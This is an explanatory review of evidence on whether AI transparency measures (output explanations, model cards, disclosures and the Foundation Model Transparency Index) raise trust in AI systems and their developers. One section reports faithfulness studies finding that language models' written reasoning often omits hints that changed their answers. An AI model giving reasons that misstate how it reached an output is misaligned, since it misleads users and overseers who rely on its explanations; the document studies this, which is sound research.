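# Transparency and stakeholder trust in AI developers: the claims and the strength of the evidence

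## What transparency and trust mean, and how the link is measured

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) means making information about an AI system, or the organisation behind it, available to people outside. Governments, companies and scholars often present it as a way for AI developers to earn trust. A company may explain individual outputs, publish documents about its models, or report changes and incidents while a system is in use (dynamic transparency). It may submit to an audit, a structured check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, or display a certification label, which shows the public that a product has met such criteria. Some writers also count ethical design and public consultation as transparency.

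The first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), was adopted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, and includes a principle on transparency. Under Principle 1.3, everyone with an active part in building or running AI systems should provide meaningful information, so that people know when they are dealing with AI and can understand and challenge its outputs. The word "trust" is absent from the principle but appears in the OECD's commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, which describes transparency as also involving public discussion and dedicated bodies that will "increase acceptance and trust". The commentary offers no evidence for this link. It also pairs trust with acceptance, although people may accept a technology because they cannot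 avoid it.

Explainability, a system's capacity to give people an understandable reason for a particular output, is narrower than transparency. A bank can explain why it refused a loan without publishing anything about how the scoring system was tested. The bank is the deployer, which uses AI in its own products, services or decisions, and the firm that built the scoring system is the developer. The stakeholders are all those with an interest in what the developer does, here the loan applicant, the bank, the developer's investors and staff, and the regulator. They may want different things. *Foundations of Organizational Trust*, a study from management research, sorts stakeholders by whether they are inside or outside an organisation and how deep their relationship with it is, and uses this to predict which of six qualities, including transparency, each type will care about.

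### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

Trust is the willingness to depend on a system or organisation whose conduct one cannot fully check. This follows *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. A regulator with access to all of a developer's test records has less need to trust the developer, because it can check the records. Transparency may therefore replace some trust with checking, so a survey that finds no rise in trust does not necessarily mean that the transparency was useless.

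Mayer and colleagues also assumed a trustee that acts by its own will, which fits a company better than software. Lee and See extended the idea to machines in *Trust in automation*, where they define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

Trustworthiness, as distinct from trust, is whether a system or organisation deserves to be trusted, whatever people think of it. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with trustworthiness. Lee and See describe cases of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept trusting a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*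 (2024) calls trust that does not match trustworthiness "unwarranted". If a disclosure raised everyone's trust in a careless developer, it would count as a success on most questionnaires but leave the public worse off.

### Ability, integrity and benevolence

Mayer and colleagues proposed that people judge how trustworthy another party is by its ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is competence in the relevant area, integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, and benevolence is a wish to do that person good apart from any profit motive. When a company sells a chatbot for questions about medicines, people judge its ability by whether its engineers can make a chatbot that gets doses right. They judge its integrity by whether it will keep a promise not to sell their conversations, and its benevolence by whether it would warn them of a fault even if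 it lost sales.

Suppose the company announces that the chatbot gets one dose in fifty wrong. A reader may think less of the company's ability and more of its integrity, and the theory does not predict which change will matter more. It is also unclear where openness belongs in the theory. Mayer and colleagues tied it to integrity or benevolence, whereas *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) classifies transparency under ability.

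Mayer and colleagues proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before people have seen how the other party treats them, and that benevolence matters more later. Most people never deal with anyone at an AI company. If the proposal holds for them, openness would have to affect their trust largely through integrity. Before they learn anything about the company, their survey answers will reflect their propensity to trust, a stable readiness to trust others that varies between people.

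In *The effects of transparency perceptions on trustworthiness perceptions and trust*, Tomlinson and Schnackenberg (2022) linked transparency to trust between employees and their managers. They divided transparency into disclosure, clarity and accuracy, and proposed that each affects trust by shaping perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. The paper treats transparency as a perception, as does *The dimensional structure of transparency*, a research summary from Case Western Reserve University that defines it as the perceived quality of information. A study that uses this definition measures how open people think an organisation is, which may have little to do with what the organisation has published.

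### How a disclosure could lead to trust in a developer

For a disclosure to raise trust in a developer on its merits, the company must publish it, and the audience must notice, understand and believe it. The audience must also take it as a sign of ability, integrity or benevolence, and apply that judgment to the company as well as the product. Part of this sequence comes from psychology. According to *Trust in AI* (2024), people judge trustworthiness accurately only if the cues are relevant and available, and if they detect them and interpret them correctly.

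Laws that require publication can still fail to give people the information they need. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "specification gap" between the goals of disclosure rules and the information the rules obtain. For example, California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their training datasets, but someone who wants to know whether a particular document was included needs a way to search the dataset for it.

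Users may not notice what developers disclose. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes warning fatigue, in which people who see the same notice repeatedly start to treat it as background text. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) raises the worry that news readers will scroll past long AI disclosures, or take the presence of a disclosure as proof of openness. For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people and asked which transparency features they believed their AI tools had. The gap between the features respondents wanted and those they thought were available was much wider among ordinary users than among people who build AI products. Builders may use better-documented tools, or they may know where to look.

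Bracamonte and colleagues, as summarised in *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), showed non-experts short and long versions of model cards, the standard documents that describe a model's purpose, performance and limits. The non-experts found the longer cards less understandable. A company that makes its documents more complete, as a regulator or engineer may want, can therefore make them harder for lay readers to understand.

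Getting people to believe a disclosure is harder, because outsiders can seldom verify what they read. Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can tell by questioning a finished model whether the developer obtained consent from the people whose data it used. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, recommend cues that are expensive to produce, since these are harder for a dishonest company to fake. Unlike a policy page, which costs almost nothing, an outside audit costs money and may reveal something embarrassing.

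Readers who believe a disclosure may still draw an unexpected conclusion from it. According to *The Transparency Trap*, people may take a notice that an answer "may be inaccurate or incomplete" as a mark of honesty instead of a reason for caution. Disclosure can also lower trust when its content is unwelcome. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Unconventional Insights for Managing Stakeholder Trust* gives the example of a firm that publishes executive pay and so reveals how far it exceeds the pay of front-line staff.

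Most studies don't examine whether trust in an AI product extends to the company that makes it. Liao and Sundar model only trust in the AI, not in its maker, though they note that users cannot always separate the two. Some users clearly can. For example, a person may rely on a chatbot for recipes but refuse to tell its maker anything private. When another organization deploys the AI, users may credit that organization instead of the developer. A patient who likes a hospital's AI service may never learn who built it.

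These losses compound. If seven people in ten passed each of the six steps, about twelve in a hundred would complete all six. But Liao and Sundar stress that people often judge by heuristics, or quick rules of thumb, when they lack the time or knowledge to study the information they are given. Someone who thinks "a company that publishes this much has nothing to hide" has skipped most of the steps. That person does trust the company, but would trust it just as much if the documents were worthless.

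### What researchers measure

Most studies measure trust by asking participants how far they agree with statements, usually on a five- or seven-point scale, and averaging the answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rate ten such statements after a fact-checking task. The statements cover the system's competence and honesty and the participant's willingness to act on its information. One is that the system "was developed with good intentions", which concerns its developers, yet the answer counts towards a score for trust in the system. Good scales do respond to evidence. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that scores on a three-item trust scale by McGrath and colleagues shifted when the researchers changed how trustworthy the system was, and predicted people's intention to rely on it.

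In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and concluded that the field confuses measuring trust, a state of mind, with measuring trustworthiness, a property of the system. They found no explicit attempt at verification or validation in 34 of the papers.

Reliance means acting on a system's output, as opposed to saying that one trusts it. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on, and a clerk may distrust one but have to use it. More reliance also doesn't mean better judgement. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 answers right. A user who accepts all 100 accepts 20 errors. Another, who accepts 75 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones, relies on the system less but judges more answers correctly. For this reason, Raees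 and Papangelis (2026) included only studies that separated good reliance from bad in their review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They found 22, of which 20 had tested novices.

Measures of choice and willingness to pay are closer to what companies care about. Researchers ask people which of two products or firms they prefer, or how much extra they would pay for one with an audit, for example. The responses reflect a company's standing better than whether people rely on a single answer. But they also reflect price, habit and taste, and respondents can say they would pay more without spending any money.

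### What each kind of study can prove

In a cross-sectional survey, each person answers once. The results can show that people who find a company open also tend to trust it, but not which came first, since people who already trust a company may give it credit for openness. Answering both questions on the same form can also make the two answers more alike, a problem known as common-method bias.

Vignette experiments address the direction of the link by asking people to rate short invented descriptions whose details vary at random. Prissé and colleagues described AI companies by five features, each at three levels, giving 243 possible profiles. They recruited 702 people through Telegram groups in Singapore, and 600 completed the experiment. Each rated 40 profiles, but the researchers discarded the first 13 as practice, without telling the participants, which left 16,200 ratings. A company at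 the lowest level of all five features received a rating of about 2.9. The rating rose by 1.8 points if the company fully explained how its technology works and by 0.9 if it explained selectively. It rose by only 0.14 if the technology could cope with a variety of complex environments.

Each participant saw a randomly assigned profile, so the explanations caused the higher grades. But participants were reacting to a sentence saying that the company explains itself. They did not have to find an explanation, understand it or judge whether it was true, and Prissé and colleagues observe that nothing in the text suggested the explanation would be comprehensible. The experiment therefore skips the earlier steps that real disclosures have to get through.

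In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose attributes vary at random, and their choices show how much each attribute matters to them. If price is one of the attributes, researchers can work out how much money a label or an audit is worth to buyers. For example, if a label makes up for a £2 higher price, buyers value it at £2. The second part of the Singapore study used a simpler, related design. Participants saw 20 pairs of companies, alike except for one feature in each, and picked the company they trusted more from each pair. Choosing forces a trade-off that people can avoid when giving ratings, but the choices are still hypothetical.

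Field studies follow people dealing with a real organisation. *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999) tracked employees' trust in their top managers for 14 months. In a nine-month quasi-experiment, a comparison without full random assignment, trust rose after the firm introduced an appraisal system that staff found more acceptable. The system affected trust through employees' perceptions of managers' ability, benevolence and integrity. The study was realistic because employees had to notice and believe the change for themselves, but other events may have changed their opinions at the same time. One workforce is also a small basis for claims about the public and AI companies.

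### How to read the results

A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two things vary together. If 200 users rate both a company's openness and their trust in it, and the correlation is 0.5, those who score it high on one tend to score it high on the other, with plenty of exceptions.

Variance explained is the share of the differences between people that a predictor accounts for, though the predictor doesn't necessarily cause those differences. With a single predictor, it equals the correlation squared, so if openness ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with trust, they account for a quarter of the variance in trust. Survey papers often report one figure for a whole model. If openness, fairness, privacy and past experience together explain 60 per cent of the variance in trust, openness might account for very little of it.

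The standardised difference is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual answers spread. If people who saw a disclosure rate their trust at 4.6 out of 7, people who did not see it rate theirs at 4.3, and the standard deviation is 1.5, the standardised difference is 0.2, which is small by convention. About 58 per cent of those who saw the disclosure would score above the average of those who did not, compared with 50 per cent if the disclosure had no effect.

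Heterogeneity is how much the true effect varies from study to study, beyond chance. It matters most in a meta-analysis, a calculation that pools many studies, such as the one on explanations and trust. Two meta-analyses could report the same average effect of 0.2 but differ in how much the true effects vary around it. If their standard deviation is 0.05, trust would rise a little in almost every setting. If it is 0.3, the same practice would lower trust in roughly a quarter of settings. A company deciding whether to publish something therefore needs to know the heterogeneity as well as the average.

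## Do explanations of an AI system's outputs raise trust in it?

Explanations raise trust in an AI system slightly on average, but in several experiments they also made people more likely to accept wrong outputs. Nearly all of this research measures trust in the system, not in the company that built it.

### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution shows how much each fact about a case counted towards the output. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), one of the most widely used methods, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Suppose a lender's model gives applicants 50 points on average and gives one applicant 44. SHAP adds the facts about her one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how far each fact moves the score. The model would give her 70 points on her income alone, 40 on a missed payment alone and 44 on both. Income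 adds 20 points when it comes first and 4 when it comes second, so its share is the average, 12. The missed payment lowers her score by 10 points when it comes first and 26 when it comes second, so its share is −18. Added to the average score of 50, the two shares give her score, since 50 + 12 − 18 = 44.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to the copies closest to her real data. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They may describe the model well for people like her and badly for everyone else.

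Either method could raise trust by showing that the system relies on relevant factors, or lower it, for instance by showing the applicant that her postcode counted for more than her debts.

A counterfactual explanation names a small change that would have altered the output, such as £3,000 more in yearly income. This gives the applicant something to act on, which may improve her opinion of the system even if its scores are inaccurate. An example-based explanation shows her similar past applicants and what happened to them, so she can judge whether the comparison is fair. Interpretable models, such as a scorecard of six yes-or-no questions, need no separate explanation because people can read the rule itself. Users can therefore check the whole system as well as a single output.

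Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, explain their answers in prose, often without being asked. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that these explanations are arguments that an answer is correct and do not necessarily describe how the model reached it. Fluent prose is easier to follow than a bar chart of weights, but it can also persuade people who have not checked it.

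### The average effect on trust

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies selected from 1,305. They found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4 per cent (0.196 squared) of the differences in trust between people.

The same effect looks larger on another scale, so a company can quote whichever figure suits it. If every study had compared two equal groups, one with explanations and one without, a correlation of 0.196 would be equivalent to a standardised difference of 0.4. About 66 per cent of the people who saw explanations would then score above the average of those who did not.

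The confidence interval is narrow because it describes only the average effect. Atf and Lewis report an I-squared of 78 per cent, which means that most of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences rather than chance. They estimate the variance of the true effects (tau-squared) at 0.009, which gives a standard deviation of 0.095.

Researchers usually pool correlations on the Fisher z scale, where z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), because sampling error there depends less on the size of the correlation. On that scale 0.196 becomes 0.199. About two standard deviations either way gives a range of roughly 0.01 to 0.39, or correlations of 0.01 to 0.37. If Atf and Lewis calculated tau-squared on the correlations themselves, the range hardly changes. In a new setting, explanations might make almost no difference to trust or might have nearly twice the average effect. The true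 correlation would be negative in about one setting in fifty.

These calculations depend on a paper with several inconsistencies. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in the abstract and "weak" in the text. The pooled value is 0.196 in their table and 0.194 in the text, and the upper limit of the interval is 0.218 in one place and 0.210 in another. They also give Z, the estimate divided by its standard error, as both 17.126 and 7.68. The interval of 0.174 to 0.218 fits the larger value. The smaller would widen the interval to roughly 0.15 to 0.24, still well above zero.

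A more serious problem is that Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative research, yet they count 30 qualitative studies. Interviews don't normally produce a correlation, so it is unclear what those studies contributed to the calculation. The paper doesn't list the 90 studies, so other researchers cannot repeat the work.

Atf and Lewis also checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, by looking at a funnel plot, which charts each study's effect against its precision. A gap where small studies with weak results should appear suggests that some went unpublished. People often disagree about whether a funnel plot is lopsided, so many researchers add a statistical test.

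The definition of trust also limits the finding. Atf and Lewis treat trust as confidence in a system and a sense that its behaviour is predictable. This is closest to what Mayer and colleagues called ability, and it leaves out the integrity and benevolence of the people who run the system. A bank's customers could find its loan model more predictable after reading an explanation and still believe the bank wants to overcharge them. The analysis also excludes generative AI, so it does not cover the chatbots many people now use.

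*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), one of the more positive experiments, tested explanations of software for Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the best settings of a process by trying promising ones in turn. Trust scores rose with explanations in the form of rules, pictures or plain language. For rules, the total rose from 56.4 to 59.9, about 0.4 of a standard deviation. But familiarity with such systems also rose, from 2.0 to 2.4 out of 5, and so did propensity to trust, which theory treats as a stable trait. Some of the increase in trust scores may therefore come from people spending longer with the software.

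### Whether people decide better

If explanations help people tell good outputs from bad ones, people should make better decisions with them. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, tested this in a meta-analysis of 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles. The outcome was how often people chose correctly between two options, such as approving or rejecting an applicant.

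People who received AI advice with explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. Most of that gain came from the advice. People who received explanations outperformed those given the same kind of advice without them by only 0.09 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.16). With a difference of that size, about 54 per cent of people with explanations would outperform the average person without them.

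Even this estimate may be too high. Haag graded each study's risk of bias, based on factors such as whether the researchers assigned people to groups properly and reported all their results. The gain was 0.05 in low-risk studies, which chance could explain, compared with 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07, and its interval included zero. Haag's statistical test found no sign of publication bias.

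The kind of explanation made little difference. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could be due to chance. Haag suggests that how well the explanation suits the task may matter more. With a counterfactual, people have to imagine a different case, which could help someone learning a task but may distract someone who has to sort images quickly.

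Haag did not measure trust, and the two meta-analyses draw on different sets of studies, so comparing them directly is risky. But if explanations raise trust by about 0.4 standard deviations and correct decisions by less than 0.1, much of the added trust does not improve people's judgement. People may simply feel more comfortable with advice they would have followed anyway. They may also accept more good advice and more bad advice, so that the gains and losses cancel out.

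### Doctors and investors

An older review covers clinicians, who can often judge AI advice against their own training: *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024). It screened 778 articles and included 10. Five found that explanations raised trust, three found no effect, and two found that explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on the explanation. The risk of bias was at least moderate in all ten.

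A count of this kind treats every study equally, although one had 295 physicians and another had two. The larger studies' results also differ. Liu and colleagues asked the 295 physicians, who worked in three Taiwanese hospitals, about their attitudes, and those who found AI results easier to understand were more inclined to trust them. Gaube and colleagues gave 223 physicians X-rays with and without annotations explaining the AI's advice. The annotations did not change how confident the physicians were in their diagnoses, but they did improve the accuracy of the 117 who were not radiologists. They did not improve the accuracy of the 106 radiologists.

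The review by Rosenbacke and colleagues also describes mistakes clinicians make with explanations. Naiseh and colleagues interviewed physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs and found that some skipped the explanations because they took too long or seemed redundant. Others looked at them only to confirm what they already thought. The review's search ended in March 2023, so it provides almost no evidence about language models.

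Evidence on investment advice is thinner. The working paper *Transparency Features in Robo-Advice* (Jonaityte, 2026) reviewed research on automated investment advice. Its database search returned 1,000 records, but its findings are based on only the seven studies available in full. None tested an explanation of why a robo-adviser had recommended a particular portfolio. The closest, an experiment on pension dashboards, measured what people knew and expected, not whether they trusted the provider.

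Presentation does matter. In a study by You, Yang and Li, people received information about how well an algorithm predicted outcomes. A summary raised trust without making people less willing to take the algorithm's advice, while a detailed version took more mental effort and made them take the advice less often. Daschner and Obermaier varied how accurate the advice was. Bad advice lowered trust sharply, but near-perfect advice did not raise it above the level reached with moderately good advice. If this holds more widely, an explanation that exposes a mistake could lower trust in a system by more than many reassuring explanations can raise it.

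Jonaityte recommends "calibrated transparency", which is short, layered information that people can understand, plus access to human help. The advice is sensible, but seven mixed studies give it little support. Jonaityte also proposes that transparency benefits experienced and financially literate investors most, but notes that no study supports this claim.

### Trust in wrong answers

Experiments that deliberately include wrong answers can show whether explanations raise trust in those as well as in correct ones. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people hard factual questions along with answers from a fictional language model, Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, and each came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. When no sources were given, explanations raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2 to 78.2 per cent, and with wrong ones from 78.2 to 82.8 per cent. Agreement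 with wrong answers was high even without explanations because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. After a correct answer with an explanation, 28 per cent said they would be likely to ask one, compared with 71 per cent after an answer without an explanation.

On these figures, explanations led to 4.6 fewer correct decisions per hundred when the system was wrong and 11 more when it was right. If all mistakes were equally serious, explanations would therefore improve decisions overall for any system that is right more than about three times in ten. But when someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, accepting one wrong answer could do more harm than doubting many correct ones.

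Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates science problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, and participants earned more for judging the answers correctly. One group saw only the answer. Other groups saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates while working on a problem), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

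| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues: answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
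| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and arguments for an answer persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their data support this only in part. The traces made people accept many more correct answers but barely changed how often they accepted wrong ones. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3 per cent. Palod and colleagues attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, which gave them little basis for judging an answer shown alone.

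People shown arguments for and against accepted wrong answers least often, 7 points less than the answer-only group. But with 25 people in each group and four wrong answers per person, chance alone would often produce a gap of about that size.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, ran a larger and better controlled test. They asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and decide on each candidate twice, first on their own and then after seeing a language model's recommendation. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both knew the candidate's education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a score for personality fit, which mattered most, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it.

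People should then have overruled the AI more often, and they did, but less so if they had seen its reasoning. In the second half, they agreed with the AI 77.3 per cent of the time when its reasoning was hidden and about 81.5 per cent of the time when it was visible. One line of reasoning raised agreement as much as three. The extra information improved accuracy by 18.2 points for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 for those who saw a brief version and 15.0 for those who saw a long one. This may be partly because visible reasoning had already helped people slightly in the first half, leaving less room to improve. The experiment measured trust as agreement with the AI, so it shows a change in reliance and not necessarily in attitude.

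The problem extends beyond language models. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate six job applicants with the help of an algorithm that scored three of them 40 per cent too low. Half of the participants also saw bar charts showing how each qualification affected the score. The researchers designed the charts to expose the mistakes. For example, one chart showed that an applicant had lost points for English, although their CV listed fluent English.

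The charts raised people's self-rated understanding of the algorithm from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5. But when the scores were wrong, people who saw the charts stayed closer to them than people who did not. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. Many participants seem to have taken the chart as support for the score instead of comparing each bar with the CV.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) adds a possible reason. The researchers put errors into a model's reasoning and asked people to assess it. Trust depended mostly on whether people agreed with the model's final answer, even when its reasoning was flawed, and people who trusted the model more were less likely to find the errors. It's hard to tell whether trust made people miss errors, since missing an error would also give them no reason to lose trust.

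### Reasons that misstate how the model worked

An explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that actually influenced the output. An unfaithful one can be clear, plausible and even correct about the subject but wrong about the model. A hiring system might reject someone because of their age but give lack of experience as the reason. An applicant who believed this would have no reason to complain about age discrimination.

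Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what influenced the answer. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a different answer, such as a remark that the user prefers option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), earlier tests of two models from early 2025 found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in as few as 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint, including hidden metadata and information that the model ought not to use. Faithfulness varied with a model's design, its training and the type of hint.

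The percentages call for caution because, as the title of *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) indicates, they change with the classifier. The classifier is the method that decides whether reasoning counts as acknowledging the hint. A model that mentions the hint in passing may pass one version of the test and fail another.

Readers seem poorly placed to notice when an explanation is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people rated answers with unfaithful explanations as highly as answers with genuine ones when they saw the two separately. Palod and colleagues found a similar result when they asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0 per cent of the arguments for an answer and 56.5 per cent of the reasoning traces, even though the traces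 came from the model that had produced the answers and a different model had written the arguments afterwards.

Users of commercial chatbots often can't make even this comparison. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text.

### Calibrated trust as the aim

Many researchers, including Hunsicker and colleagues, reply that explanations are meant to calibrate trust, not to raise it in every case. Atf and Lewis cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who makes the related argument that being able to understand a model may lead people to distrust it.

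Under this defence, a developer that advertises explanations as a way to win trust would have to accept that good explanations of a poor product should reduce trust in it. The experiments also suggest that most explanations do not calibrate trust very well, because people need some way to check an output before an explanation of it is much use to them.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, links to sources raised agreement with correct answers by about 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. Adding explanations weakened this benefit. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves (69.7 per cent, compared with 83.3 per cent when the explanations were consistent). Companies could point out the contradictions that their models produce.

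Sources can also go unchecked. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. Those who clicked on one after a wrong answer were right 37 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for those who did not, although those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) asked people to compare the same pairs of answers before and after adding explanations. Naming the sources raised trust more than any other kind of explanation, but only for factual or technical questions. Participants largely ignored sources on matters of opinion, and they did not always trust the better answer more.

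*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that listed each claim in a language model's answers to questions about research papers, along with the evidence for it. The 26 participants trusted the model 0.44 standard deviations less than they did with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on its answers did not change significantly. Time pressure may partly explain this, since several participants edited little of what the model had written.

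## What AI companies disclose about themselves, and whom it reaches

Outsiders judging an AI company depend largely on what it publishes about itself, because an explanation of one output is little help. AI developers publish more about how people may use their models than about how they built them, and most ordinary users have never heard of the main documents. In the Singapore experiment described earlier, openness raised trust ratings of fictional companies more than any other feature.

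### What developers publish

The best-known documents are model cards and system cards. A system card covers the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself, and the largest companies' system cards have become long reports on safety testing. Developers also publish summaries of their training data, which California requires under AB 2013. Their risk reports describe how much harm a company thinks its models could do and what it has done to prevent it. Some companies gather these documents on a transparency page, along with their rules for users and figures on how often they enforce them.

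Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that summarises these documents as trading cards, covers 28 models that nine companies released between April 2025 and September 2026. According to the site, the document for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is 28,000 words long, which would take an average reader nearly two hours.

Long disclosures are not necessarily useful. Smith and colleagues cite an audit of more than 32,000 model cards that found information was often missing or uneven. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, which cover areas including fairness and privacy.

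### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build other products, such as chatbots. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored the companies that make these models on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies against 100 criteria worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and labour used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about misuse.

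The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. They compiled reports for six others from public sources. Two of the researchers then scored each company separately on each criterion and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time, so the criteria seem clear enough to apply consistently. Companies could dispute their first scores, and the average rose by 9.71 points at that stage. The scores mostly describe models that were current in mid-2025.

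The average Index score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. The top group, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all of which sell mainly to businesses, averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. The companies behind the best-known chatbots were all in the middle or bottom group.

| Topic | Criteria | Average share of points earned | Example of what a company must disclose |
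|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 5 | 15% | How much data it used |
| Usage data | 5 | 25% | How much people use the model |
| Computing power | 9 | 26% | Energy used in the final training run |
| How it acquired the data | 12 | 31% | Its main sources of licensed data |
| Risks | 5 | 32% | Results of risk tests done before release |
| Capabilities | 4 | 40% | Results of capability tests |
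| Monitoring after release | 7 | 43% | Major security incidents |
| Release | 8 | 69% | A log of changes to the model |
| Acceptable use | 5 | 69% | Which uses it forbids |
| Safeguards for customers' products | 5 | 75% | Advice on responsible use |

Companies tend to publish what helps them. All 13 published their terms of use, which a company can rely on in court. Twelve published results of capability tests, which help sell a model, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits and that copyright cases discourage openness about training data. These pressures do not fully explain the differences, since IBM earned all 34 points for the resources behind its model while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues attribute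 most of the variation to the companies' own choices.

A company earns a point on the Index by publishing information, whether that information is favorable or not. A developer whose model did badly on risk tests would score the same as one whose model did well, provided both published their results. Companies can also earn some points by stating that they lack a piece of information and naming who has it. A high score therefore means that outsiders have more material for judging a company, not that the company is trustworthy. The Index doesn't measure public trust either, so it can't show whether companies that publish more are trusted more.

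### Why the average fell by 17 points

The 2025 average is about 17 points below the 2024 average of 58, but only nine of the 100 criteria stayed the same. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 and altered the other 36, often to make them stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, even one as broad as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same information in both years could have lost many points.

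The group of companies also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports first-time scores of 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. The other nine companies average about 49, which is nine points below the 2024 average, while the full group is 17 points below it. The nine-point comparison is still rough, because the 2024 average included five companies that the researchers did not score in 2025.

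The share of companies that submitted a report when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, partly because they publish new information in the process. Mistral's score fell by 37 points in the year it stopped submitting a report, but Anthropic's fell by only five points when it stopped.

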